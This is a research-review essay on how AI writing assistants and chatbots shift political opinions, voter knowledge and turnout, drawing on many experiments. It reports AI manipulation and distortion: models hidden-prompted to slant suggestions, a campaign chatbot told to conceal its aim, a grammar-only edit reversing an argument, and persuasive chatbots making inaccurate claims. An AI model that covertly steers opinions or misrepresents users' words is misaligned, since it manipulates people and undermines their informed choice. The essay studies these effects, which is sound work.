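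Another possible explanation is that the suggestions contain good arguments, which would persuade people in any format. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this by giving one group the assistant's arguments as a list before they wrote. The list had less effect than the suggestions did, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole shift. But the comparison doesn't isolate the act of writing, because a list is also easier to skim or ignore than a suggestion that appears in the middle of the user's own sentence.

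The remaining explanations involve the writing itself, and Williams-Ceci mentioned three to Dolan. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have just written, because a mismatch is uncomfortable. They may have had no firm opinion and infer one from their own text. Or writing about one side may make its arguments easier to recall during the survey. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

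One result from the first experiment complicates all three. About 30% of the people with an assistant accepted none of its words, and their attitudes moved too. These people chose to refuse, so the comparison with the control group is no longer randomized. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people accept fewer of the suggestions they disagree with. The refusers should therefore have included many opponents of the assistant's view, which makes their shift towards it harder to dismiss. They may still have written something closer to the suggestions in their own words.

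The second experiment also fixed a weakness of the earlier work. Jakesch and colleagues had not asked participants for their opinions before the writing task, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to defend it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked weeks beforehand, which reduced that risk and let them measure how much each person's opinion changed. The control group's attitudes did not shift.

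### Warnings

Most participants did not notice the slant. About three-quarters of those in the later experiments called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. In the 2023 experiment, people were more likely to notice an imbalance when the assistant disagreed with them, but even then only 30% did.

Telling participants that the assistant was biased, either before or straight after they wrote, did not reduce the shift, although Williams-Ceci and colleagues had expected it to help. "Nothing helped", said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The participants were spread over four topics and several conditions, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not a large one.

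A warning that an assistant is biased may fail because people still have to work out which of their thoughts came from the assistant. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work better if they appeared next to the suggestions.

### How much carries over to ordinary assistants

The lean deliberately built into these experiments was strong and took some effort to produce. When participants argued firmly for the other side, GPT-3 went along with them, so Jakesch and colleagues added a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence to steer the model back to the intended view. Without such instructions, an assistant would often have helped people argue for what they already believed.

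In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full sentences that the assistant suggested supported the intended side and 8% were balanced, so its net lean was at least 80 percentage points. If an ordinary assistant favours one side in 55% of its suggestions and the other in 45%, its net lean is 10 points. If influence is proportional to lean, the effect would fall from 0.2 SD to about 0.025 SD. This estimate is rough because proportionality is a guess, and the true effect could be larger or smaller. Potter and colleagues, for example, did not find that the models with the most slanted replies moved people most.

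### What default help does to a draft

Default edits change what a text says. Tsirtsis and colleagues had nine models improve real posts, or turn arguments into posts, on 13 contested topics. They told the models to keep the writer's voice and meaning, then used software to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Gemma 3, a small model from Google, made the posts it improved more favourable on every topic except atheism.

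Those topics included feminism and abortion, but also Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the change may be a general preference for positive wording rather than a lean to the left. The opinions the models gave when asked were only moderately correlated (0.41) with the direction of their edits, and on atheism the two pointed in opposite directions. Questionnaires are therefore a poor guide to this kind of lean.

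A small edit can also reverse an argument. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, which was supposed to correct only the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

They also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy use of an LLM was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took neither side. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals and then received a version from Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT. Readers who didn't know which version was which rated the writers' opinions 4.5 points out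 of 100 more extreme in the AI versions, and their confidence 7.8 points higher.

The two results may be compatible. Röttger and colleagues gave the models the writer's position, as a rating, bullet points or a full paragraph, and the models stated it more forcefully. Many of the heavy users in the other study gave the model an open question, and it may have hedged. Those users also chose to rely on the model, so they may have had no strong view to begin with.

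Writers edited only 23% of the AI versions and preferred them to their own in 63% of cases, although most said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. Disclaimers about this made no clear difference to how often they edited. The study measured how writers came across, not whether their own opinions changed, so it can't confirm that people come to believe what default assistants write for them.

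### From the writer to the reader

Default writing help can still influence the people who read the result. Röttger and colleagues showed paragraphs from their main study to 7,996 new readers. The AI versions moved readers 1.4 points further towards the writer's position on a 100-point scale than the writers' own versions did.

The advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had most changed the impression of the writer, and zero where it had changed that impression least. Röttger and colleagues conclude that this distortion explains the advantage. But the AI also changed weak paragraphs more than strong ones, so the larger advantage may partly reflect how unconvincing the originals were. Either way, the help strengthens whichever side the writer is on. If both sides use it equally, much of the effect cancels out, even though individual readers shift their views.

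A lean in the edits would not cancel out in this way. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled what could happen if an AI edited posts across a whole social network. In their model, each person's opinion is a mix of their original view, with weight *λ*, and the views they read in other people's posts, with weight 1 − *λ*. The AI moves every post part of the way towards a fixed position, so that only a share *m* of the writer's own view survives. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the final shift in average opinion is the shift from a single round of editing multiplied by

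(1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)).

Suppose average support for a policy is 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, the AI's position is 0.60, and editing preserves 90% of each view (*m* = 0.9). One round of editing makes the average post 0.02 more favourable. With *λ* = 0.3, the multiplier is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9, so average opinion eventually rises by almost 0.04. The shift grows because the edited posts influence readers, who then write slightly more favourable posts, which the AI edits again.

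In simulations on a real Twitter network, with 60% of users relying on the AI, the multiplier reached 8.9. The changes of opinion came from a model, which assumes that people keep revising their views in response to what they read and never discount a post because an AI polished it. The multiplier is also largest when people are least stubborn, but people are probably stubborn about abortion, the topic simulated here.

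## Chatbots used as voter guides

Experiments with chatbots as voter guides have found clear gains in knowledge, but much weaker evidence of any effect on votes. Knowledge, vote choice and turnout are separate outcomes. A voter can learn from a chatbot which party wants to cut a benefit and still vote as before, or learn nothing about policy and miss the election because the chatbot gave the wrong deadline.

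### True and false statements

The UK AI Security Institute, which surveyed British chatbot users after the 2024 election, also ran randomised trials with 2,858 UK residents. In the first trial, Luettgau and colleagues asked 1,147 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed with 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Eight statements were true and came from reports by think tanks of different political leanings, and eight were false. Each person then researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or a search engine, and rated all the statements again.

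With either source, people came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less. The gap between ratings of true and false statements grew more on researched topics than on the others, by 0.26 on the log-odds scale of the researchers' statistical model. This means that research raised the odds of a higher rating for a true statement, relative to a false one, by about 30%. Chatbot users finished in 18 minutes on average, instead of 20.

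Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots and search increased knowledge equally. The estimated difference was 0.02 in the chatbots' favour, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. That interval ranges from the chatbot group gaining about 30% less than the search group to gaining about two-thirds more.

The researchers had decided in advance that any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 was too small to matter. To show that two methods are equal in this sense, the whole interval has to fit inside that range, as in the first row here:

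| Interval around the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.03 to 0.04 (invented) | Equal for practical purposes |
| −0.09 to 0.13 (the trial) | No difference detected, but equality not shown |
| 0.06 to 0.18 (invented) | Chatbot users learned more |

The trial's interval extends past both ends of the negligible range, so it leaves room for differences that matter. The paper wrongly treats this as support for a null result. Even with an estimate of exactly zero, the trial would have needed about five times as many people to get the interval inside the range. The firmer result is that chatbot users learned something, which is evidence against the fear that chatbots mostly spread falsehoods.

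In a separate trial, 1,711 people did their research with GPT-4o. One version had the default prompt, another had instructions to support the user's existing beliefs, and a third had instructions to argue for a randomly chosen view. The instructions made no detectable difference to knowledge (0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12).

This result is surprising because chatbots instructed to persuade people usually succeed, but the knowledge score may have hidden an effect. A chatbot that argues for a random side pushes people towards the truth about half of the time and away from it the other half, so the two effects cancel out in the score. The published model has no term for the side the chatbot took, so people could have moved towards that side without affecting the result.

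Policy views shifted in a progressive direction with both chatbots and search. The shift was 0.23 on the same scale, almost as large as the gain in knowledge. The difference between the two sources was 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.16. The trials included no questions about parties or votes.

Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports similar results from two American experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help, and about as much as people who used Google. However, those who engaged directly with ChatGPT understood the material better than the Google users.

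Both comparisons are becoming dated. Luettgau and colleagues did not test the newer chatbots that search the web. Most search engines also now show AI-written summaries, as they point out, so a trial today would partly compare two ways of reading text from an LLM.

### BallotBot and the official guide

The BallotBot study comes closer to a real vote. Ash and colleagues recruited 1,463 California voters in October 2024 and assigned each of them one of three measures on the November ballot. Proposition 32 would have raised the minimum wage to $18, Proposition 33 would have allowed more rent control, and Proposition 36 increased penalties for some theft and drug crimes. Half of the participants got the state's official guide as a web page, and the other half got BallotBot, a version of GPT-4o mini that drew its answers from the same guide.

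Participants kept the guide or BallotBot open while they answered five multiple-choice questions, and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. The groups did equally well on basic questions, which the first page or two of the guide covered. On questions that required reading further, the guide group got 76% right and BallotBot users scored 13.7 percentage points higher, reducing the error rate from 24% to 11%. BallotBot users were also about 7 seconds faster on these harder questions, but more than 5 seconds slower on the basic ones.

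Some of this gain came from participants using the bot to look up answers. They sent BallotBot about 6,800 messages, more than a third of which were quiz questions pasted in. People who use a chatbot this way may not remember what it tells them. A week later, participants took another quiz without either source, and both groups got about 66% right.

BallotBot users were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer on the harder questions. Ash and colleagues take this as a sign that the bot made people better judges of their own performance. A simpler explanation is that users were wrong less often, since their average confidence hardly changed and overconfidence fell by almost exactly as much as errors did (13.6 and 13.7 points). The drop still matters because a voter who is sure of something false is unlikely to check it.

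The bot did make people more curious. Those who used it spent 20 seconds (80%) longer looking into a question they had written themselves, although they were no more likely to find the answer. At the end, about 12% of them opened the information on another ballot measure, compared with 7% of the guide group.

After election day, 913 of the participants reported whether and how they had voted. The approximate intervals below follow from the published standard errors:

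| Reported behaviour | Guide group | Difference with BallotBot, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted on the assigned measure | 85% | −0.7 | −5 to 4 |
| Voted for president | 93% | −2.3 | −6 to 1 |
| Yes on Proposition 32 | 66% | +1.0 | −10 to 12 |
| Yes on Proposition 33 | 53% | +8.6 | −5 to 22 |
| Yes on Proposition 36 | 53% | +9.0 | −3 to 21 |

BallotBot probably did not raise turnout by more than a few percentage points compared with the guide. But there was little room for a rise, because nearly everyone in the guide group said they had voted for president.

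The figures for vote choice are much less informative. Ash and colleagues describe them as imprecise and generally indicating a null effect, but two of the three estimates are close to 9 points, which would be very large if real. Each estimate comes from only 218 to 262 voters, so effects of that size could easily be due to chance. Proposition 32 lost by less than 3 points, and the experiment could not have detected an effect several times that size.

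The participants also voted very differently from California as a whole. Propositions 33 and 36 each got 53% support in the guide group, compared with 39% and 70% statewide. More than half of the sample were Democrats and 17% were Republicans. A bot that informs voters might have a different effect on an electorate with different starting views.

### Young voters without a party

Semra Sevi, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, and colleagues ran three experiments with nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who had no party affiliation, a group that might be easier to influence. About 2,000 of them took part in the last experiment, close to the 2024 election. Participants talked to a chatbot that used party platforms, speeches and voter guides to explain where the parties stood on the issues each person cared about.

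Macdonald (2026), writing for the university, reports that knowledge of the parties' positions rose by about 13 percentage points on the issues people cared about and about 4 points on others. Sevi told Macdonald that there was "little effect on party preference or voting intention". *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), a preprint describing three experiments with the same kind of bot, also reports weaker effects on vote preferences than on knowledge.

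Sevi suggests that young people may not want to side with a party, even when they know more about it, because American politics is so polarised. The team plans to test this in Canada, where she expects party labels to put people off less.

Alternatively, people may have changed their minds in different directions. A neutral guide wouldn't necessarily move everyone towards the same party. If it shows a young voter who cares about abortion rights that the Democrats are closer to her view, and another who wants lower taxes that the Republicans are closer to his, both may change their vote while the average stays the same. To detect this, researchers need to know which party each person's answers pointed to.

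*Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?* reports experiments with ordinary voting advice applications during Britain's 2024 general election. The researchers had access to the advice each participant received, so they could test whether people moved towards the party it favoured, and they did. This result is compatible with that of the previous study, which lacked this information. The British tools also gave people a ranking or match, which may move preferences more than an explanation of each party's position does.

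### A guide based on Ballotpedia

A team including researchers at Stanford University tested another chatbot with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign. The bot took its information from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan online encyclopedia of American elections. The control group used whatever sources they preferred. This makes the comparison more realistic than BallotBot's, because voters outside an experiment choose their own sources and often skip the official guide.

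Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that people who used the bot expressed a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party. They also chose candidates who matched their policy preferences more closely. This last result supports the idea that a guide can change individual votes without favouring a side, since voters on the left and the right can both end up with a better match.

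The higher intention to vote can be consistent with BallotBot's lack of effect on turnout, because one study asked people whether they planned to vote and the other asked whether they had voted. People who have just worked through a voter guide may also feel they ought to say they will vote, or guess that the researchers hope they will. The different control groups could matter too, since an official guide might encourage people to vote about as much as a bot does, while a person's usual source, such as a quick look at social media, might encourage them less.

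*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes a national survey in which many adults were open to using AI for voter information but worried about its accuracy and bias. People who used the paper's voter guide chatbot rated it as trustworthy and unbiased.

### Why a purpose-built guide may be a poor model for ChatGPT

All three American guides use a method called retrieval-augmented generation or something close to it. The software first looks up passages in a chosen set of documents, and the LLM then writes its answer from them. This limits the bot's errors if the documents are accurate and the bot sticks to them. BallotBot gave no answer in about 11% of its exchanges, often because the guide it drew on did not contain the information. A general chatbot can instead use what it learned in training or the results of a web search.

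The researchers also gave each BallotBot user a bot that covered only the relevant measure, so it did not have to identify what was on the user's ballot, which is a hard part of the problem. When someone asks ChatGPT who is on the ballot, it has to work out the district, find the current list of candidates and leave out last year's.

*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes an October 2026 test in which the Washington Post asked six general chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every county in the United States. For an address in Missouri, ChatGPT included a Senate race that was not on the ballot. For one in Wyoming, Claude listed local politicians as candidates for federal office. The chatbots often relied on inaccurate websites that appeared to be partly AI-written. OpenAI and Anthropic have partnerships to supply their chatbots with reliable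 election information, but these did not prevent serious mistakes.

Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports that 48% of chatbot voter guides did not name the congressional district, and 22% of those that did named the wrong one. So out of every 100 guides, about 41 named the right district and 11 named a wrong one. The omissions, which the article's subtitle counts as errors, are much less harmful than wrong districts because voters can see that something is missing.

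General chatbots may also recommend a candidate. Sevi's bot is neutral by design, and BallotBot answered only from an official document with arguments for and against each measure. Neither could have recommended Karen Bass to Mia Taylor, the Los Angeles voter, as a way to keep out a Republican, since that requires judging which candidates can win. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Republican lost and that both Bass and Nithya Raman reached the general election. Tests of party recommendations have found that chatbots can favour some parties over others even when given only a voter's policy views.

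Such requests may be rare, however. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzes 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were specifically about elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or roughly one in 50 of the election conversations, included a request for a recommendation on whom or what to vote for. The estimate is rough because it represents at most about 25 conversations in the sample. People may also ask for recommendations more often in the last days before an election, when they have the ballot in front of them. Still, if most users want to know where candidates stand, neutral guides are a better model for everyday use than Taylor's conversation suggests.

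Differences between users may matter as much as differences between chatbots. The experiments gave a guide to everyone in the treated group, including people who would never have looked for one. Stanford Impact Labs notes that people with little political knowledge are the least likely to use voter guides. They may also have the most to learn, so an experiment that includes them could find larger gains than the same guide would produce among people who seek it out.

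The Stanford team plans to compare a newer guide, VoteMate, with the leading general LLMs on accuracy, neutrality and which questions each will answer. It also plans to compare VoteMate with other sources that voters use.

### Errors about how to vote

A chatbot that gives the wrong date or leaves out a required step can affect turnout without saying anything about politics. Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, commissioned a large test for such errors during the 2026 campaign. The test covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers used Google's most common autocomplete suggestions, word for word, as their questions.

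*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. That is the better measure of accuracy, but the figure more relevant to turnout is the 5.9% of answers that could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a step.

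About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The rate a typical voter would encounter therefore depends on which chatbots people use, and the 13.9% does not measure it. The test, which collected more than 150,000 answers in total, may also have received different replies from those a person gets in the app, where the chatbot can have other instructions and tools.

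Chatbot makers' own tests do not settle whether voters get accurate answers. Anthropic tested two models on more than 600 prompts about the midterms and found that Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. It concluded that users consistently reach up-to-date information. But a search only helps if it finds a reliable page and the chatbot reads it correctly. In the Washington Post's test, the mistakes often came from bad websites.

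Each state sets its own election rules, so official websites would be the safest source. The States United Democracy Center tested ChatGPT and Google's AI answers and found that they directed voters to the state's election website less than half the time.

Gardner reports that 32% of chatbot answers to voting questions in Spanish were refusals, error messages or blank, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Only 15% of the links to official sources in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. A refusal is harmless if the voter then looks elsewhere, but that is harder for someone who struggles to read the official page in English.

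A rough calculation shows how misleading chatbot answers could affect turnout. Pew's October figures imply that about 3.2% of adults asked a chatbot about practical matters such as registration (40% of the 8% who used one for election information). If each got one answer, and 5.9% of the answers could mislead, about 2 adults in 1,000 would have received a misleading one. People who ask several questions are more likely to get a misleading answer. But most people who get one would probably still vote, because they already know the date, check elsewhere or get a reminder from a campaign.

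The lost votes would come from both sides, so the effect on the margin between the candidates would be even smaller. It might not be zero, because younger adults use chatbots for election information more than older adults do. Candidates whose supporters are young would therefore lose the most votes to wrong answers.

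## Why information alone moves opinion

When Luettgau and colleagues had British adults look up political facts with either a chatbot or a search engine, policy views shifted in both groups. Facts may therefore be enough to change minds even when nobody is arguing for a side. Researchers can test this by building a chatbot that argues for a side and then removing its facts, its information about the user, or its instruction to persuade.

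### Chatbots that campaigned for a candidate

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments before three national elections. In the US experiment, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful, rely on facts and tailor its arguments to the participant. Before and after the conversation, participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump).

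Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards her. People who already supported the chatbot's candidate moved less, so the effect on the whole sample was smaller. On average, people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot ended up 2.9 points apart from those who talked to the pro-Trump one. That gap combines two shifts in opposite directions, each about 1.5 points if the chatbots were equally persuasive.

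The gaps were much larger in Canada and Poland, where the researchers also told some of the chatbots not to use facts:

| Election | Participants | Gap between opposing chatbots | Gap without facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

A smaller experiment in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, had the largest effect. Among people without a strong view on the measure, the chatbots for and against it produced a gap of almost 23 points. One likely reason for the differences is that most Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before, while few had thought much about psychedelics.

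Even in the American experiment, conversations about policy had about twice the effect of conversations about the candidates' personalities (3.8 points versus 2). Lin and colleagues also examined 27 persuasion strategies that the chatbots used. In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals and calls to vote were less persuasive.

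The American result is also surprisingly close to the effect of about 2 points that Potter and colleagues found with models that shared opinions but were not instructed to persuade. The two experiments used different models and comparison groups. Still, if the instruction to persuade caused most of the effect, Lin and colleagues should have found a clearly larger effect than Potter and colleagues did.

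### Information density

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested many more chatbots and topics. Its three experiments collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 LLMs. On average, a persuasive conversation moved people 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no such conversation. People who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position moved 15.2 points.

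The researchers gave the chatbots different persuasion strategies. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience.

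The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions and 75% among the commercial models.

These figures explain why some chatbots persuaded more than others, but not why they persuaded at all. The average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, which at 0.3 points each would account for only 1.7 points of the 9.4-point effect. Perhaps the first few facts produce most of the effect. The results from Canada and Poland support this, since barring chatbots from using facts removed more than half of the effect in one country and over three-quarters in the other. The number of claims was not randomized on its own, because an instruction to use more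 facts can also change a chatbot's tone and structure.

Personalisation mattered much less. Giving the chatbots information about a participant's views, and in some versions also age, gender and party, increased persuasion by 0.43 points, from a base of 8.5. In Poland, Lin and colleagues detected no loss of persuasion when they removed personalisation, although their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. An ordinary chatbot that has no information about a voter is therefore at little disadvantage.

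### The cost in accuracy

Chatbots that used more facts also got a larger share of them wrong. Across all the British conversations, 81% of the claims were accurate, according to an LLM with web search whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. They estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people's opinions by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

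False claims don't seem to make these chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people any better. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, David Rand, a senior author of both studies, suggests that chatbots make inaccurate claims because they run out of accurate evidence and have to "start grasping at straws". If so, ordinary answers should contain fewer inaccurate claims, because they don't have to fill a whole conversation with arguments for one side.

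Errors can still favour one side. Chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries Lin and colleagues studied. In the United States, the pro-Trump chatbot scored about 22 points lower than the pro-Harris one on a 100-point accuracy scale. An LLM did this fact-checking too, and it could be politically biased. A mixed group of Democrats and Republicans agreed on average with each of the 80 verdicts they reviewed, but they saw the LLM's reasoning before judging the verdicts, which may have swayed them.

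### Removing the aim of persuading

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, come closest to a direct test of whether intent matters. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and to rate how sure they were that it was true, from 0 to 100. The 1,290 participants in the first experiment started at 82 on average. They then discussed the theory with GPT-4 and rated it again. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

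| What the researchers did | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Had the chatbot argue against the theory with evidence | 10.9 points |
| Told the chatbot to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| Told the chatbot to keep its replies short | 13.8 points |
| Warned participants that the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

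Only the version without evidence was clearly weaker than the original. It still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and emotional appeals. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The informing chatbot offered about as much evidence as the original and did much less to build rapport, yet it changed beliefs just as much.

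The intent to persuade could still matter somewhat. Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the original effect. The informing chatbot's effect was likely between 3.7 points weaker and 4.9 points stronger than the original. So the intent to persuade might account for up to about a third of the effect, but probably not most of it.

Costello and colleagues removed the informing chatbot's aim of persuading, but they still instructed it to provide facts and counterarguments against the participant's theory. This one-sided selection of facts makes the chatbot a good model of an assistant with a strong lean, but not of a balanced one.

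A single message can also have most of the effect of a back-and-forth conversation. In a second experiment with 903 people and GPT-5.2, one message tailored to the participant's theory had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. In the British experiments on political issues, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, about two-thirds as far as a conversation with the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor customised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Just reading an AI summary above the search results may therefore have much of the effect on a voter that a conversation with the same facts would have.

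### From conspiracy theories to political views

Facts seem to matter in politics too. They were key to persuasion in experiments on ordinary political opinions, which covered candidates in Canada and Poland and hundreds of policy issues in Britain. The closest political equivalent of the informing chatbot is the chat box that Aldahoul and colleagues placed beside policy questions. It shifted people's answers even though they mostly used it to ask for information.

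The effect may not be the same size for policy opinions as for conspiracy beliefs. Nearly all the good evidence about whether the moon landings were faked points the same way, so an accurate answer will be one-sided, whereas the evidence on a higher minimum wage is mixed, and an accurate answer can reflect that. Policy opinions also depend on values. A voter can learn that a higher minimum wage may eliminate some jobs and still support it because other workers would earn more.

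Voters may also have heard the arguments before, which would help explain why chatbots campaigning for Harris or Trump had so little effect. But in the second conspiracy experiment, people who said they had already heard many counterarguments were no harder to persuade than others. They may have heard only weak ones, or ones that didn't address their own reasons for believing the theory. A chatbot can answer the specific point a person raises, and it could do the same for a voter with an unusual worry about a familiar candidate.

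### When people suspect bias

A chatbot's facts have less influence on people who think it is biased against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on at least one of six questions, such as whether rent control is beneficial. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources. The strongest version included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. GPT-4.1 then tried to change participants' minds while sticking to the truth.

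Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less. Among people who had firmly held the mistaken view, the warning cut the share who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%. People who read the warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot instead of dismissing it.

Attacking the chatbot's reputation for neutrality therefore reduced its influence by only about a quarter in this experiment. Most British users thought their chatbot was neutral, so an ordinary assistant probably has nearly all the influence its facts allow. Among participants who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them. That could make a left-leaning answer somewhat less persuasive to them, though Trump supporters still moved towards Biden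 in the experiment by Potter and colleagues.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning people about bias did not reduce the influence of slanted autocomplete suggestions. One possible reason is that a suspicious person can argue back in a conversation, but an autocomplete suggestion appears as part of the person's own sentence.

### When people know the aim

Since August 2026, European Union law has required chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this disclosure weakens persuasion. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The study covered 60 issues, chosen because earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive on them. One group got no notice, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the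 label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including an order to hide its aim.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Revealing the instructions halved the shift. People who read the instructions also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

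Knowing the aim may not be enough to produce this drop. Costello and colleagues also told some participants that the chatbot would try to change their minds, and belief fell only slightly less than usual. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that participants in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues knew the aim too, and the effects in Canada and Poland were still large. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice also revealed that a campaign had told the chatbot to conceal what it was doing, which may have put people off more than the attempt to persuade.

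An ordinary assistant has not been instructed to persuade anyone, so any political lean comes from its training. An honest notice would have to say that nobody is trying to persuade the user, which would give users no reason to be on guard and might even reassure them. The same one-sided facts could therefore have more influence coming from an assistant than from a campaign chatbot that discloses its methods, although the campaign chatbot would usually supply more of them.

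### Arguing back

People may also be less inclined to argue with a machine than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to another participant, but an LLM wrote all the replies and always argued against the person's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies saw an AI's position as fixed, which would make arguing seem pointless.

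This may not apply to politics. Chen and colleagues compared political chatbots that said they were human with ones that said they were AI, and found no difference in how much they persuaded people (0.00 scale points, standard error 0.03). Perhaps people defend their political views whoever they are talking to, but don't care enough about exercise times to argue with a machine. Chen and colleagues' result is the better guide to political influence because their chatbots discussed politics.

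Arguing back seems to be associated with being persuaded less. People argued more after warnings of bias and after reading the chatbot's instructions, and their views moved less both times. But neither experiment randomly assigned people to argue or not, so arguing could be a sign of resistance rather than its cause.

People rarely argue with chatbots in everyday use, as Zu's chat logs show. Someone who asks what a ballot measure would do wants an answer and doesn't see the chatbot as an opponent. People may therefore resist a slanted answer less than they would resist a campaign's chatbot, even if they are as willing to argue with machines as with humans.

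Trust in AI also matters. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments on conspiracy theories and found that each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI added about 2 points to the effect, though people with fairly low trust still moved by more than 10 points. Voters who choose to ask a chatbot about politics probably trust it more than the average experiment participant, which is one reason experiments with general samples could understate its influence on them.

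### One-sided facts and two-sided answers

An answer can be accurate and still give only one side. In one conversation recorded by Lin and colleagues, the pro-Trump chatbot explained a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains (increases in the value of investments not yet sold). It correctly said that households with more than $100 million would pay a minimum rate of 25%. It also calculated that the owner of a portfolio that grew from $50 million to $125 million would owe $18.75 million. The fact-checking LLM rated the passage 95 out of 100 for accuracy but noted that it stressed the tax's drawbacks.

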